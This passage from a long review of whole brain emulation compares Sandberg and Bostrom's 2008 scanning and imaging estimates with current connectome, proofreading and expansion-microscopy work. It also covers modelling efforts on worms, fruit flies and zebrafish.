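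An image needs several points across a fibre to show its outline, so Sandberg and Bostrom required a resolution of about 5 nm in at least two directions. Slice thickness limits the resolution in the third direction, depth, and they assumed slices 50 nm thick. Each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, therefore covers 5 × 5 × 50 nm, or 1,250 cubic nanometres. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, connectome researchers now usually ask for voxels of 10 to 20 nm in every direction. A 10 nm cube has a volume of 1,000 cubic nanometres, so scanning a brain at the finer end of that range would produce only 25% more voxels.

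This requirement ruled out most of the imaging methods available in 2008. Magnetic resonance microscopes resolved about 3,000 nm, and ordinary light microscopes cannot separate points less than about 200 nm apart. One machine in Texas imaged tissue as a diamond knife shaved it off, and could have covered a mouse brain in about a hundred hours. It resolved details of 300 nm, enough to show cells and blood vessels but not synapses. Only electron microscopes had proved able to map the wiring of dense brain tissue.

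### Cutting, staining and imaging

Technicians first treat the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure. They then soak the tissue in osmium or another heavy metal, which binds to cell membranes, and embed it in hard resin. Electrons scatter strongly from the metal, so cell outlines stand out. A transmission electron microscope sends its beam through a slice and captures a whole picture at once. A scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam across the surface and records the scattered electrons point by point, so the number of points it records per second determines how long a scan takes.

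Some scanning microscopes have a built-in cutter. They image the top of a tissue block, remove a thin layer and image the new surface. Nobody has to handle the slices, which makes the method reliable, but a layer can't be imaged again once it is removed. A whole block also takes up too little stain for fast imaging.

Keeping the slices allows heavier staining and repeated imaging, but in 2008 technicians still collected most slices by hand, using an eyelash to scoop each one off the water behind the knife. Kenneth Hayworth, who attended the Oxford workshop, and colleagues at Harvard had built a prototype, the Automatic Tape-Collecting Lathe Ultramicrotome (ATLUM), that automated this step.

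In the ATLUM, a block of tissue 1 to 2 mm wide and 10 mm long turned on a steel axle, and a diamond knife peeled off one slice per revolution. Sensors held the knife within about 10 nm of its intended position, which allowed slices thinner than 40 nm. Each slice slid across a small pool of water onto a moving plastic tape, which gripped the front edge while the knife was still cutting the back. The tape stored the slices permanently, so a researcher could image all of them coarsely, find a neuron of interest and return to the relevant slices for detailed images.

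### The 2008 arithmetic

Sandberg and Bostrom first considered a small project, mapping the circuit that makes cells in the visual cortex of a cat or monkey respond to lines at a particular angle. The neurons involved spread through about 10 cubic millimetres, which contain 8 × 10¹⁵ voxels. A microscope with a built-in cutter recorded about 100,000 voxels a second and would have needed some 2,000 years. With the heavier stain on ATLUM slices, a microscope could record a million voxels a second, cutting the time to about 200 years.

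Cutting the block would take only three months, so imaging was the obstacle. But the project needed only about a hundred neurons. A researcher who followed those through the tape library might image a thousandth of the volume and finish in a few months.

An emulation needs every neuron, so most of that saving disappears. For a whole human brain the calculation goes as follows:

1. The brain contains 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels, which corresponds to a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres.
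2. Bundles of long fibres and the interiors of cells need only coarse images, which leaves perhaps a tenth of the voxels, 1.1 × 10²⁰, for full resolution.
3. A thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each, at a million voxels per second per beam, record 10¹² voxels a second.
4. Dividing the second figure by the third gives 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about three and a half years.

The roadmap elsewhere gives a voxel count of 1.4 × 10²¹ for the same resolution. That would require a brain volume of 1,750 cubic centimetres, well above the normal range of about 1,000 to 1,400, so the lower figure is probably right.

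Slicing would add 3.5 years, even with 1,000 machines that each cut ten times faster than the ATLUM prototype. The slices would have a total area of about 28,000 square metres. There would be more than four billion of them at the size the prototype produced.

The estimate assumes that only a tenth of the voxels need to be imaged, and the result is directly proportional to that fraction. Imaging everything at full resolution would take the same thousand microscopes 35 years.

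The images would also need a lot of storage. Sandberg and Bostrom cite John Fiala's estimate of a billion terabytes, or one zettabyte, for a full brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues now put it at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The world's digital storage capacity in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. Storage probably doesn't rule out scanning a whole brain, though. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed extracting the wiring from each batch of images and then discarding the batch, and newer compression methods shrink electron microscope images up to 128-fold without harming the later tracing.

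### Microscope speeds since 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom thought a 1,000-beam microscope was reachable within ten years, by 2018. One reason was that chip manufacturers wanted to draw finer circuits with electron beams, but a single beam was too slow for mass production. Several groups were therefore developing machines with hundreds or thousands of beams, and this work did not depend on neuroscience budgets. Such a machine is essentially a scanning electron microscope, so adapting it to brain tissue looked straightforward.

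The number of beams grew more slowly than forecast. By 2015 the German optics company Zeiss had built a microscope with 61 beams, and the leading machines now have 91. But in short bursts each of those 91 beams records about 40 million voxels per second, compared with one million in the forecast. Together they reach 3.6 billion per second, more than the one billion that the hypothetical 1,000-beam machine would have recorded.

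The average speed over months of operation is far lower because of downtime and sample changes. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at 100 to 200 million voxels a second. The 2008 calculation did not account for these interruptions, so part of the gap comes from comparing a nominal speed with a long-run average.

| Imaging a human brain | 2008 forecast | Sustained speeds today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beams per microscope | 1,000 | 91 |
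| Voxels per second, per microscope | 1 billion | 100 to 200 million |
| 1,000 microscopes, a tenth of the voxels | 3.5 years | 17 to 35 years |
| 1,000 microscopes, all the voxels | 35 years | 170 to 350 years |
| Microscopes needed to image a tenth in four years | About 870 | 4,400 to 8,700 |

A forecast that misses by a factor of five to ten after so long is fairly good, and much closer than the supercomputer price trend. More money could also make up for the shortfall, since thousands of microscopes can work on different slices at once. An advanced microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, plus about as much again for three to five years of maintenance. At those prices, the microscopes alone would cost between $4 billion and $170 billion to image a tenth of the voxels in four years. Only a handful of facilities in the world own several fast microscopes.

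A mouse brain, at about 500 cubic millimetres, is much easier to scan. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam microscopes running around the clock could image one in roughly four years. This is a projection, although some later accounts word it in a way that suggests a finished scan. Nobody has yet imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution.

### How much tissue researchers have mapped

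In 2008, the practical limit for reconstructing tissue from electron microscope images was about 0.1 cubic millimetres. The largest mammalian samples reconstructed since then are ten times that size.

| Tissue | Year | Extent | Checking by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm *C. elegans*, nervous system | 1986 | About 300 neurons, combined from several worms | Traced entirely by hand |
| Fruit fly, adult female brain | 2024 | About 140,000 neurons | Complete |
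| Human temporal cortex | 2024 | 1.05 mm³, 16,000 cells, 150 million synapses | 104 cells at first release |
| Mouse visual cortex | 2025 | 1 mm³, 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | About 1,700 axons |
| Fruit fly, adult male brain and nerve cord | 2025 | Whole central nervous system | Complete |

Scanning the female fly brain took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The map of the male also includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as a seamless map of all the neurons in one animal. Google, a partner in the project, presented it to a wider public in September 2026 in *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). Several groups have also imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, and people are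 still correcting the reconstructions.

Researchers had recorded the mouse's brain activity before taking the tissue sample. Princeton University (2025) reports that the Allen Institute in Seattle cut the sample into roughly 28,000 slices. The images fill more than a petabyte and cover 0.2% of a mouse brain. Surgeons had removed the human sample during an operation for epilepsy. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data from 0.00007% of a brain.

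The next target is 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, 2 to 3% of the whole. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme of eleven projects over five years. One project, led from Harvard, aims to map a volume of this size in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Changes in the agency's priorities seem to have affected the project's funding in early 2025, though the technical work appears to be continuing. The Allen Institute, which leads another centre in the programme, says it is still scaling up to capture the wiring of the entire mouse brain.

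Ten cubic millimetres is also the volume of the visual circuit that Sandberg and Bostrom thought might be feasible in the near term. The current projects are more ambitious, since they image the whole block instead of following a hundred neurons through it. Even so, a human brain is about 140,000 times larger than that volume.

### Tracing and proofreading

Sandberg and Bostrom reported that tracing cell membranes by hand took one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A cubic millimetre contains a billion cubic micrometres, so tracing one at that rate would take at least 500,000 working years. They recognised that hand tracing was far too slow even for small pieces of cortex and expected image recognition software to replace it.

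Tracing neurons through the images is now largely automated. Neural networks decide which voxels belong to the same cell, and others find the synapses. The software can split a neuron into disconnected pieces or merge parts of different neurons into one, and correcting these mistakes is called proofreading. Error rates have to be extremely low because one millimetre of axon crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nm apart, and a single break can cut off every synapse beyond it. Missing slices and poor alignment cause many of the errors, so careless cutting can add years of labour later.

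Proofreading is much harder in mammals than in insects. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), an essay by the project lead of the *State of Brain Emulation* report, estimates that it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. Zanichelli and colleagues give 40 hours for just the nearby part of the axon of one pyramidal cell, a common and particularly difficult type of cortical neuron. At $10 an hour for outsourced workers, that costs $400.

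The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate for a complete mouse connectome in 2023. As Schons summarises it, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. That puts proofreading at $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. The whole project could take 17 years. Human labour would account for more than 95% of the budget, so faster microscopes alone would barely reduce the total.

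The average cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen steeply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, in 2025 dollars and including every step from preparing the tissue to checking the result. The figure for recent larval zebrafish projects is about $100. Neurons in larger brains are harder to trace, so this figure understates what they would cost. Even at $100 each, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that to map either brain for about $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

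In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program designed to reduce the cost of proofreading. It learned from thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When two fragments might belong together, it scores how much the combined shape looks like a real neuron and rejects implausible joins. According to Schons, it reduces human proofreading about eightyfold and allows a rate of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

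If that means an hour of human work, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at $10 an hour. Without the eightyfold gain, the cost would be about $6 billion, which roughly agrees with the low end of Wellcome's range. Even with the gain, a human brain would need about 21 billion hours, or ten million working years. Proofreading a human connectome therefore has to become almost entirely automatic, although a mouse project could afford a large staff.

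### Molecules that electron microscopes miss

A perfectly traced connectome would still leave out much of what a level 5 model needs. Greyscale electron microscope images show shape but little about which neurotransmitters a neuron releases, which receptors sit on the receiving side of a synapse, or which ion channels line the membrane. These molecules help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires.

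Researchers can infer some of this information from shape. Synapses with a thick dark band on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, and those with a thin band appear to inhibit it. Large packets with dense cores suggest particular chemical messengers. Other differences are not visible. For example, many synapses are "silent" because they lack working AMPA receptors, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that these look the same as active ones in electron microscope images. A model built from shape alone could therefore treat silent synapses as working connections.

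Electrical connections between neurons, called gap junctions, are also easy to miss, because the two membranes are only 2 nm apart. After discussing silent synapses, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested array tomography as a remedy. This method involves staining thin slices with fluorescent antibodies, imaging them with light, washing them and repeating this with other antibodies before the final electron microscope scan. It would add several rounds of work to a scan that already takes years.

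### Expansion microscopy and barcodes

Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, enlarges the tissue instead of improving the microscope. Technicians embed a piece of brain in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue's molecules apart evenly. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nm apart are 320 nm apart, which is far enough for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. Fluorescent antibodies can label chosen proteins in the same sample, which also addresses part of the molecular problem.

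In 2025 this method reached the detail needed for a connectome. *Light-microscopy-based dense connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes LICONN, a technique that resolved about 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth in mouse cortex. The researchers traced neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscope pipelines, and labels in the same images distinguished excitatory from inhibitory synapses. They also trained software to predict some of these labels from shape alone, which could reduce the number of staining rounds.

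The sample was a thousandth of a cubic millimetre and took 6.5 hours to image. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with 80 years for a 91-beam electron microscope. But LICONN ran on a standard, fairly inexpensive instrument. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, costs $175,000 to $250,000 and records voxels 56 times faster, but its resolution has so far been much too coarse. If that speed could be combined with LICONN's resolution, one microscope could image a mouse brain in under seven years and a human brain in about 19,000. About 4,700 microscopes could then image a human brain in four years, and buying them would cost roughly $1 billion.

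Handling the tissue would be a large job. A 16-fold expansion in every direction increases the volume about 4,000 times, so a human brain would become nearly 6,000 litres of gel. Each extra round of antibody staining would add imaging time.

The non-profit E11 Bio labels neurons with protein barcodes. It uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, and each neuron produces its own combination. Once antibodies make the markers visible, software can recognise two fragments of the same neuron even if the tissue between them is missing. In mouse hippocampus, the method, called PRISM, made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than a single colour did, and it matched fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. E11 Bio (2024) expects barcodes and cheaper imaging to reduce the cost of a whole-brain connectome at least a hundredfold.

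The weak point of barcoding is delivery, because the best virus given through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of the cells in a brain. The method does not help with neurons that have no barcode. It also requires a living brain, since the neurons themselves have to make the proteins. A person to be emulated would therefore have to receive the viruses well before death, and the method could not be used on brains already in storage.

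### A mouse connectome for $100 million

Schons argues that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could together make a full mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million. Later in the same essay, he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions, assuming that proofreading becomes almost entirely automatic.

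The higher figure is easier to defend. An eightyfold cut would reduce Wellcome's proofreading estimate to between $90 million and $260 million. E11 Bio expects expansion microscopy to cost a tenth as much as electron microscopy, which would reduce the cost of imaging to between $20 million and $30 million. The total would then be $110 million to $290 million, so reaching $100 million would require either every improvement to work as well as its developers hope or barcodes to remove much of the remaining labour. The improvements also come from separate experiments on small samples. The PRISM demonstration used fivefold expansion, far less than LICONN's, and covered about 1/50,000 of a mouse brain.

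Schons estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, a thousand times the mouse figure. That multiple is roughly the ratio of neurons in the two brains. But imaging costs depend more on volume, and a human brain has up to 2,800 times the volume of a mouse brain. Scaling by volume would put the estimate closer to $300 billion.

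## Tests on worms, flies and fish

To turn a connectome into a working model, a modeller also needs to know how strongly each synapse acts, how each neuron responds to its inputs and how both change with experience. Researchers must either measure these properties in living animals or infer them from the scan. The worm and the fruit fly already have complete wiring maps, and ordinary computers can run models of their nervous systems. They therefore show how hard it is to get from a connectome to a working model when scanning and computing are no longer obstacles.

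### From structure to function

Sandberg and Bostrom list the data needed to model even a small patch of cortex. For each neuron, a modeller would need the types of ion channel, their positions on the membrane and the cell's firing pattern. For each synapse, the modeller would need the chance that a spike releases any transmitter, the size of the response, how quickly the synapse weakens under repeated use, and the rule for lasting changes in its strength. One database of cortical neurons covered 135 electrical, 234 geometric and 51 genetic properties.

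Electrical recordings can supply some of these values. A researcher injects current into a neuron, records its voltage, and has a program search for channel densities that make a compartment model respond in the same way. These searches work, but they don't find a unique answer, because different combinations of channels can produce the same activity. The combinations that work form narrow, separate groups, so a model can still fire incorrectly when every value is roughly right.

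Nobody can record like this from every neuron in a large brain, so an emulation has to take most of its values from the scan. In 2008, the evidence on whether a scan could supply them was mixed. Synapses seemed to change in size and curvature as they strengthened, which an electron microscope can show. But the geometry of two neurons did not reliably predict how strongly one drove the other. For one common type of cortical cell, some studies found that shape predicted the firing pattern and others found no link. Gene activity looked more promising, since the activity of certain ion-channel genes correlated strongly with the currents through those channels.

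Even accurate values would be enough only if a model can work without a theory of the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption non-organicism. Their example is rhythmic firing across groups of neurons, which may help the brain bind separate features into one object. If the rhythm arises from the properties of the neurons, an accurate model of the neurons will produce it, even if the modellers do not know about it.

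The roadmap gives no earliest year for any of this. Unlike computing, this step had no past trend to extrapolate, because nobody had a measure of how well researchers can deduce function from structure. Extra money could also increase the number of microscopes far more reliably than it could improve understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom's nearest thing to an indicator is the quality of synapse models, which they thought might track progress in neuroscience generally.

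### Thirteen possible complications

An emulation may need more than neurons and synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom informally rated thirteen further features by how likely an emulation is to need them and how much trouble they would cause.

| Feature | Needed? | Difficulty if needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor |
| Short-term adaptation of synapses | Very likely | Minor |
| Undiscovered neurotransmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Minor |
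| Undiscovered ion channels | Very likely | Minor |
| Volume transmission (signals that diffuse through the space between cells) | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Chemical environment of the body | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Growth of new neurons and remodelling of branches | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glial cells | Possible | Minor |
| Ephaptic effects (electric fields acting on neighbouring neurons) | Possible | Medium |
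| Dynamical state (the brain's activity at the moment of scanning) | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Analog computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| True randomness | Very unlikely | Medium to profound |

The ratings are reassuring because the complications rated likely are all easy to handle, while any that would pose profound problems are rated very unlikely. Some of these ratings are well supported. A scan of dead tissue loses the brain's ongoing activity, but people have recovered from cold-water near-drowning in which brain activity temporarily stopped, so probably only the most recent memories would be lost. Quantum states in neurons should decay about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons fire.

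The rating for undiscovered neuromodulators is harder to accept. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and the table lists unknown ones as a minor problem because they would resemble known ones. Yet the accompanying text describes quantitative models of all these interactions as "a sizeable challenge". These statements can both be true, because adding a chemical to a program is easier than measuring its effects, but an emulation needs those measurements.

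Later work on worms suggests that even a tiny nervous system is a large challenge. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like signalling molecules, and biologists have matched 461 pairs of a peptide and a receptor that it activates. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them. They also describe a 2023 study in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often differed from what the wiring map predicted, because some of them travel outside the synapses. This suggests that the rating of "somewhat likely" for such volume transmission was too low, at least for worms.

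Long-term learning is missing from the table. The row on synaptic adaptation covers only temporary changes, which fade within minutes. Sandberg and Bostrom treat lasting change as a basic requirement and discuss it separately.

### The worm

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that no obstacles appeared to exist "to attempting to emulate an invertebrate organism today". They thought that modest computer clusters could already run compartment models of snail, ant and fly brains. They did not claim that an attempt would succeed, and they noted that biologists had mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986 but still lacked detailed electrical recordings of its very small neurons. They suggested that snails and flies might be promising targets instead.

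Several projects have tried to emulate the worm, which is a millimetre long. Its 302 neurons (300 in some recent counts) have about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. The best-known project is OpenWorm, an open-source collaboration that started around 2011. *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* quotes a member who said the first goal was to connect a model of the neurons to a physical model of the body, so that researchers could tell from the body's movements whether the neurons were behaving properly.

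The OpenWorm modellers soon ran short of measurements. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrical recordings existed for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so they borrowed values from related channels in other species. In the version published in 2018, the neurons sent signals to the body, but the body sent no sensory signals back. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't follow a scent or learn. *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (Asterisk, 2025) concludes that the project has made no substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, and attributes this to a lack of data.

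Movement alone is weak evidence that a model is right. In 2014 a programmer named Busbice used the worm's wiring map to drive a small robot, and some people thought this meant somebody had uploaded a worm. According to *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, Busbice appears to have set every connection to either +1 or −1, with no measured strengths.

David Dalrymple, a researcher at MIT, proposed to collect the missing data. His project, Nemaload, relied on optogenetics, then a new technique, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. The worm is transparent, so light can reach its neurons. Nemaload would have disturbed neurons in living worms many thousands of times and recorded how the others responded. In 2011 Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, and he expected to finish the worm himself in two or three years. Another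 commenter put the chance that no worm would be emulated by 2015 at 90%. Asterisk reports that Dalrymple abandoned the project in 2012, while Zanichelli and colleagues say it ended in 2013.

In a later comment on the forum post *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), Dalrymple admitted that he had been overconfident about how hard the project would be with the microscopes and machine learning of 2012, and even more overconfident that other people would continue it. He saw very little work towards the goal between 2014 and 2017, and thought that such a project was a poor fit for academic careers.

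The most complete worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. Its body has 96 muscles and moves through simulated fluid, and what the worm senses there feeds back to the neurons. The model reproduces the zigzag path that real worms take towards an attractive chemical. Removing the synapses and gap junctions, or the neurons' branches, impaired the simulated worm's forward movement.

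BAAIWorm is still some way from an emulation. It omits more than half of the neurons and all behaviour other than this one kind of movement, and its synapses don't learn. The modellers checked only five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. A program then adjusted the synapses until activity across the network resembled recordings from real worms. It could give the synapses properties that conflict with what biologists know about each neuron's transmitter. A network fitted this way can produce the right output through mechanisms that differ from the worm's, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation by the roadmap's definition.

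Better recordings would narrow the choice, but no one has yet recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. Researchers make the neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, and film them through a microscope. Schons says the main obstacle is motion, because a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and bends its body into shapes that no current software can follow. He reports that recordings have reached half of the neurons only in immobilised worms, and less than a third in freely moving ones. The second figure may be too low, since Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that measured about 150 head neurons in some sixty freely moving worms. Each session lasted only 16 minutes, at fewer than two images a second.

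In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks to predict worm brain activity without modelling the biology. With recordings from 284 worms, the predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. If the length of a good prediction is inversely proportional to the error, reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, requires a ninefold smaller error. That would take nearly five doublings, or roughly 8,400 worms.

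### The fly

The fruit fly's wiring map is excellent, but air-filled breathing tubes run through its brain and scatter light, so recordings of the whole brain rarely resolve single neurons. A model of the fly therefore has to rely mainly on structure.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, taken directly from the map of the female brain. Every neuron is a simple integrate-and-fire unit whose voltage leaks away between inputs. To find how strongly neuron A affects neuron B, the model multiplies three numbers:

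- the number of synapses from A to B,
- +1 if A's transmitter excites other neurons or −1 if it inhibits them, with software having predicted the transmitter,
- a constant, *W*, that is the same for the whole brain.

Shiu's team fitted only one value, *W*. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other electrical values came from earlier studies of flies.

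The team then activated taste neurons in the model, and separately the neurons that sense movement of the antennae, and followed the activity through the brain. They compared the results with real flies by checking whether the predicted neurons became active, whether silencing a neuron stopped the behaviour, and whether activating a neuron with light triggered it. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91% of the model's 164 predictions were right. The model also correctly predicted that one little-understood type of taste neuron inhibits feeding.

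This is a surprisingly high score for a model with one fitted number. Synapse counts and transmitter types evidently contain much of the information needed to predict where a strong signal will go, at least in circuits that run fairly directly from a sense organ to a muscle. That was far from obvious in 2008. But a model can correctly predict whether a neuron is necessary for feeding and still get the timing and strength of the activity wrong. The team had also tuned *W* on the feeding circuit, so the tests on antennal grooming are more independent.

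The model leaves out a lot. Its neurons fire only when stimulated, whereas many real neurons fire spontaneously. The wiring map did not include gap junctions, so the model has none. Dopamine, serotonin and octopamine only excite other neurons in the model, although in a real brain they modulate neurons' activity in complicated ways. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the feeding test and that the model does not fly, socialise, sing or learn.

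In another model from 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues used knowledge of a circuit's purpose to fill in properties missing from its wiring map. They simulated about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system from partial wiring maps and set the unknown electrical properties of each cell type by training the network to detect motion in film clips. The trained neurons developed response properties that biologists had measured in real flies, including a preference for movement in particular directions. The method depended on having the right connections and knowing whether each one excites or inhibits. It also works only where researchers know what a circuit is for, which is more understanding of function than the roadmap's approach was meant to require.

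Simulated fly bodies have advanced separately from simulated fly brains. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues described a simulated fly with 67 body segments that walks, flies and turns much as real flies do. It is controlled by an artificial neural network that was trained partly to imitate recorded flies and does not use the fly's own wiring. Another project, NeuroMechFly, has connected Lappalainen's model of the visual system to a simulated body so that one fly can follow another. A simulated fly can therefore move realistically with very little of its brain emulated, so judging such a demonstration requires knowing which movements the connectome produces.

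Directly measuring the strengths of the fly's connections may be more feasible than the number of neurons suggests. The 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion possible pairs, but only 0.01% of these, or about two million, share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers could assume that unconnected pairs have little direct effect on each other, and use experiments to measure the rest. The worm results give reason for caution, because signals outside the synapses would make this assumption false.

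### The fish

The larval zebrafish offers the best chance of studying both brain structure and function in one animal. Its brain is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons, and the larva can survive for long periods under a microscope with its head held in gel. Most of its neurons use spikes, as mammalian neurons do.

In March 2025, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google released ZAPBench, a set of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish. The fish saw moving patterns, flashes and changes in light for two hours. Electrodes on its motor nerves detected when it tried to swim, and the display responded as if it had. The team then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope to map its wiring. Schons wrote in 2026 that the team expected to finish the map that year, and that the project had cost more than $10 million since 2019.

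ZAPBench tests how well software can forecast the activity of the fish's neurons from their recent activity, including in one experimental condition left out of training. One of the first entries worked directly on the three-dimensional video instead of on separate neurons. It did better than the alternatives when given only a short stretch of earlier activity, and about as well when given more. Forecasting further ahead remained difficult. None of these programs had data on how the fish's neurons connect, so researchers will be able to add the wiring map to a model and measure how much its predictions improve.

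A smaller study already suggests that the improvement could be considerable. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of one fish's brainstem that holds the eyes steady. They then built a very simple model that set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

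Even the ZAPBench recordings are coarse in time. The microscope captured about one image of the brain per second, while some zebrafish neurons fire 40 to 50 times a second in bursts. Voltage indicators are much faster, and one group has used them to film roughly a quarter to a third of the brain at more than 200 images per second. So far that group has shown data from a single fish.

### Synapses that never change

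None of these brain models learns from experience, because their synapses keep the same lasting strengths however long the program runs. This hardly matters in a test of whether sugar makes a fly extend its mouthparts, which takes seconds, but it rules out most of what an emulation is supposed to do. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that a human emulation without synaptic change would be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories. It might still hold a thought for a moment, since ongoing firing may be enough for working memory.

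The learning rules are harder to obtain than the wiring. An electron microscope gives a single picture of each synapse, taken after death. To find out how a synapse changes over hours or days, researchers would have to watch it repeatedly in a working brain and know which signals reached it. This is easier with neurons in a dish, but a rule measured there may not hold in a living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no substantial dataset on plasticity exists for the larval zebrafish, even though it is one of the easiest animals to observe.

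It is also uncertain how complicated the rules need to be. Existing models range from a single number per synapse to simulations of more than 30 interacting substances. Biologists had linked about 200 chemicals to synaptic plasticity by 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that many of these were duplicate ways of doing a few basic jobs, such as starting a change and maintaining it. In that case, a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what experiments show. But lasting changes also require neurons to switch genes on, and nobody knew whether a model could leave that process out.

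Small brains have this problem too. A zebrafish larva that repeatedly hears a harmless noise gradually stops trying to escape, and the long-lasting form of this learning requires its neurons to make new proteins. Worms learn which smells signal food, and male flies remember being rejected by a female. The roadmap's milestone for insects and snails included learning, so no published model has come close to meeting it.

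### Data, effort and the choice of animal

Zanichelli and colleagues describe current brain models as "severely data-constrained". Very few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same animal, and those that do often lack molecular data. Researchers also need to intervene on neurons, not just record them, because two neurons may fire together either because one drives the other or because a third drives both, and recordings alone can't distinguish these cases. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed intervening on every neuron in the worm, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

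Computing power was never the obstacle in these animals. Schons calculates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has. The worm's wiring map came first and sufficient computing soon after, but four decades later researchers still don't know enough to turn the map into working neurons. This counts against Sandberg and Bostrom's guess that computing or the funding of large scanning facilities would arrive last. If mammals follow the same order as the worm, they will not have been emulated by the dates the roadmap gives for sufficient hardware.

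A small nervous system can be harder to study than a large one, as Schons argues in reply to critics who often cite the worm as proof that brain emulation does not work. The worm squirms, its tough skin blocks chemical labels, and many of its neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, so standard models and recording methods fit them poorly. Yet researchers have recorded about 70% of the neurons in a fish that has more than 300 times as many neurons as the worm.

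The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and no dedicated institute has tackled the worm. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes the worm as the first test of models built from molecular, wiring and activity data together. Schons thinks that about $100 million would pay for combined datasets from several adult insects or young fish. Given how little has been spent, the lack of a working worm emulation is weak evidence that emulation is impossible, but much stronger evidence against forecasts, such as Dalrymple's, that a wiring map and a new technique would be enough.

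The worm is an awkward test case, but that is less reassuring about mammals, because their brains are too large and opaque for anyone to record completely. The best recordings from mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning the link between structure and function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying it to scans of larger brains. Fish are a better starting point than worms, since their neurons are more like those of mammals. Even within a species, what researchers learn from one brain may not carry over to another. Training the video-based ZAPBench model on two other zebrafish beforehand did not improve its predictions for a third, though this was a single early attempt and the model had no wiring map.

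## Large simulation projects and their promised dates

Researchers cannot yet simulate a worm's nervous system convincingly, but since 2005 they have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. A modeller without a wiring map can generate the connections at random, so the size of the network depends on the computer, not on knowledge of the brain. Two large projects nevertheless set dates of 2019 and 2023 for a simulated human brain, and neither produced one by its date.

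### Simulations running by 2008

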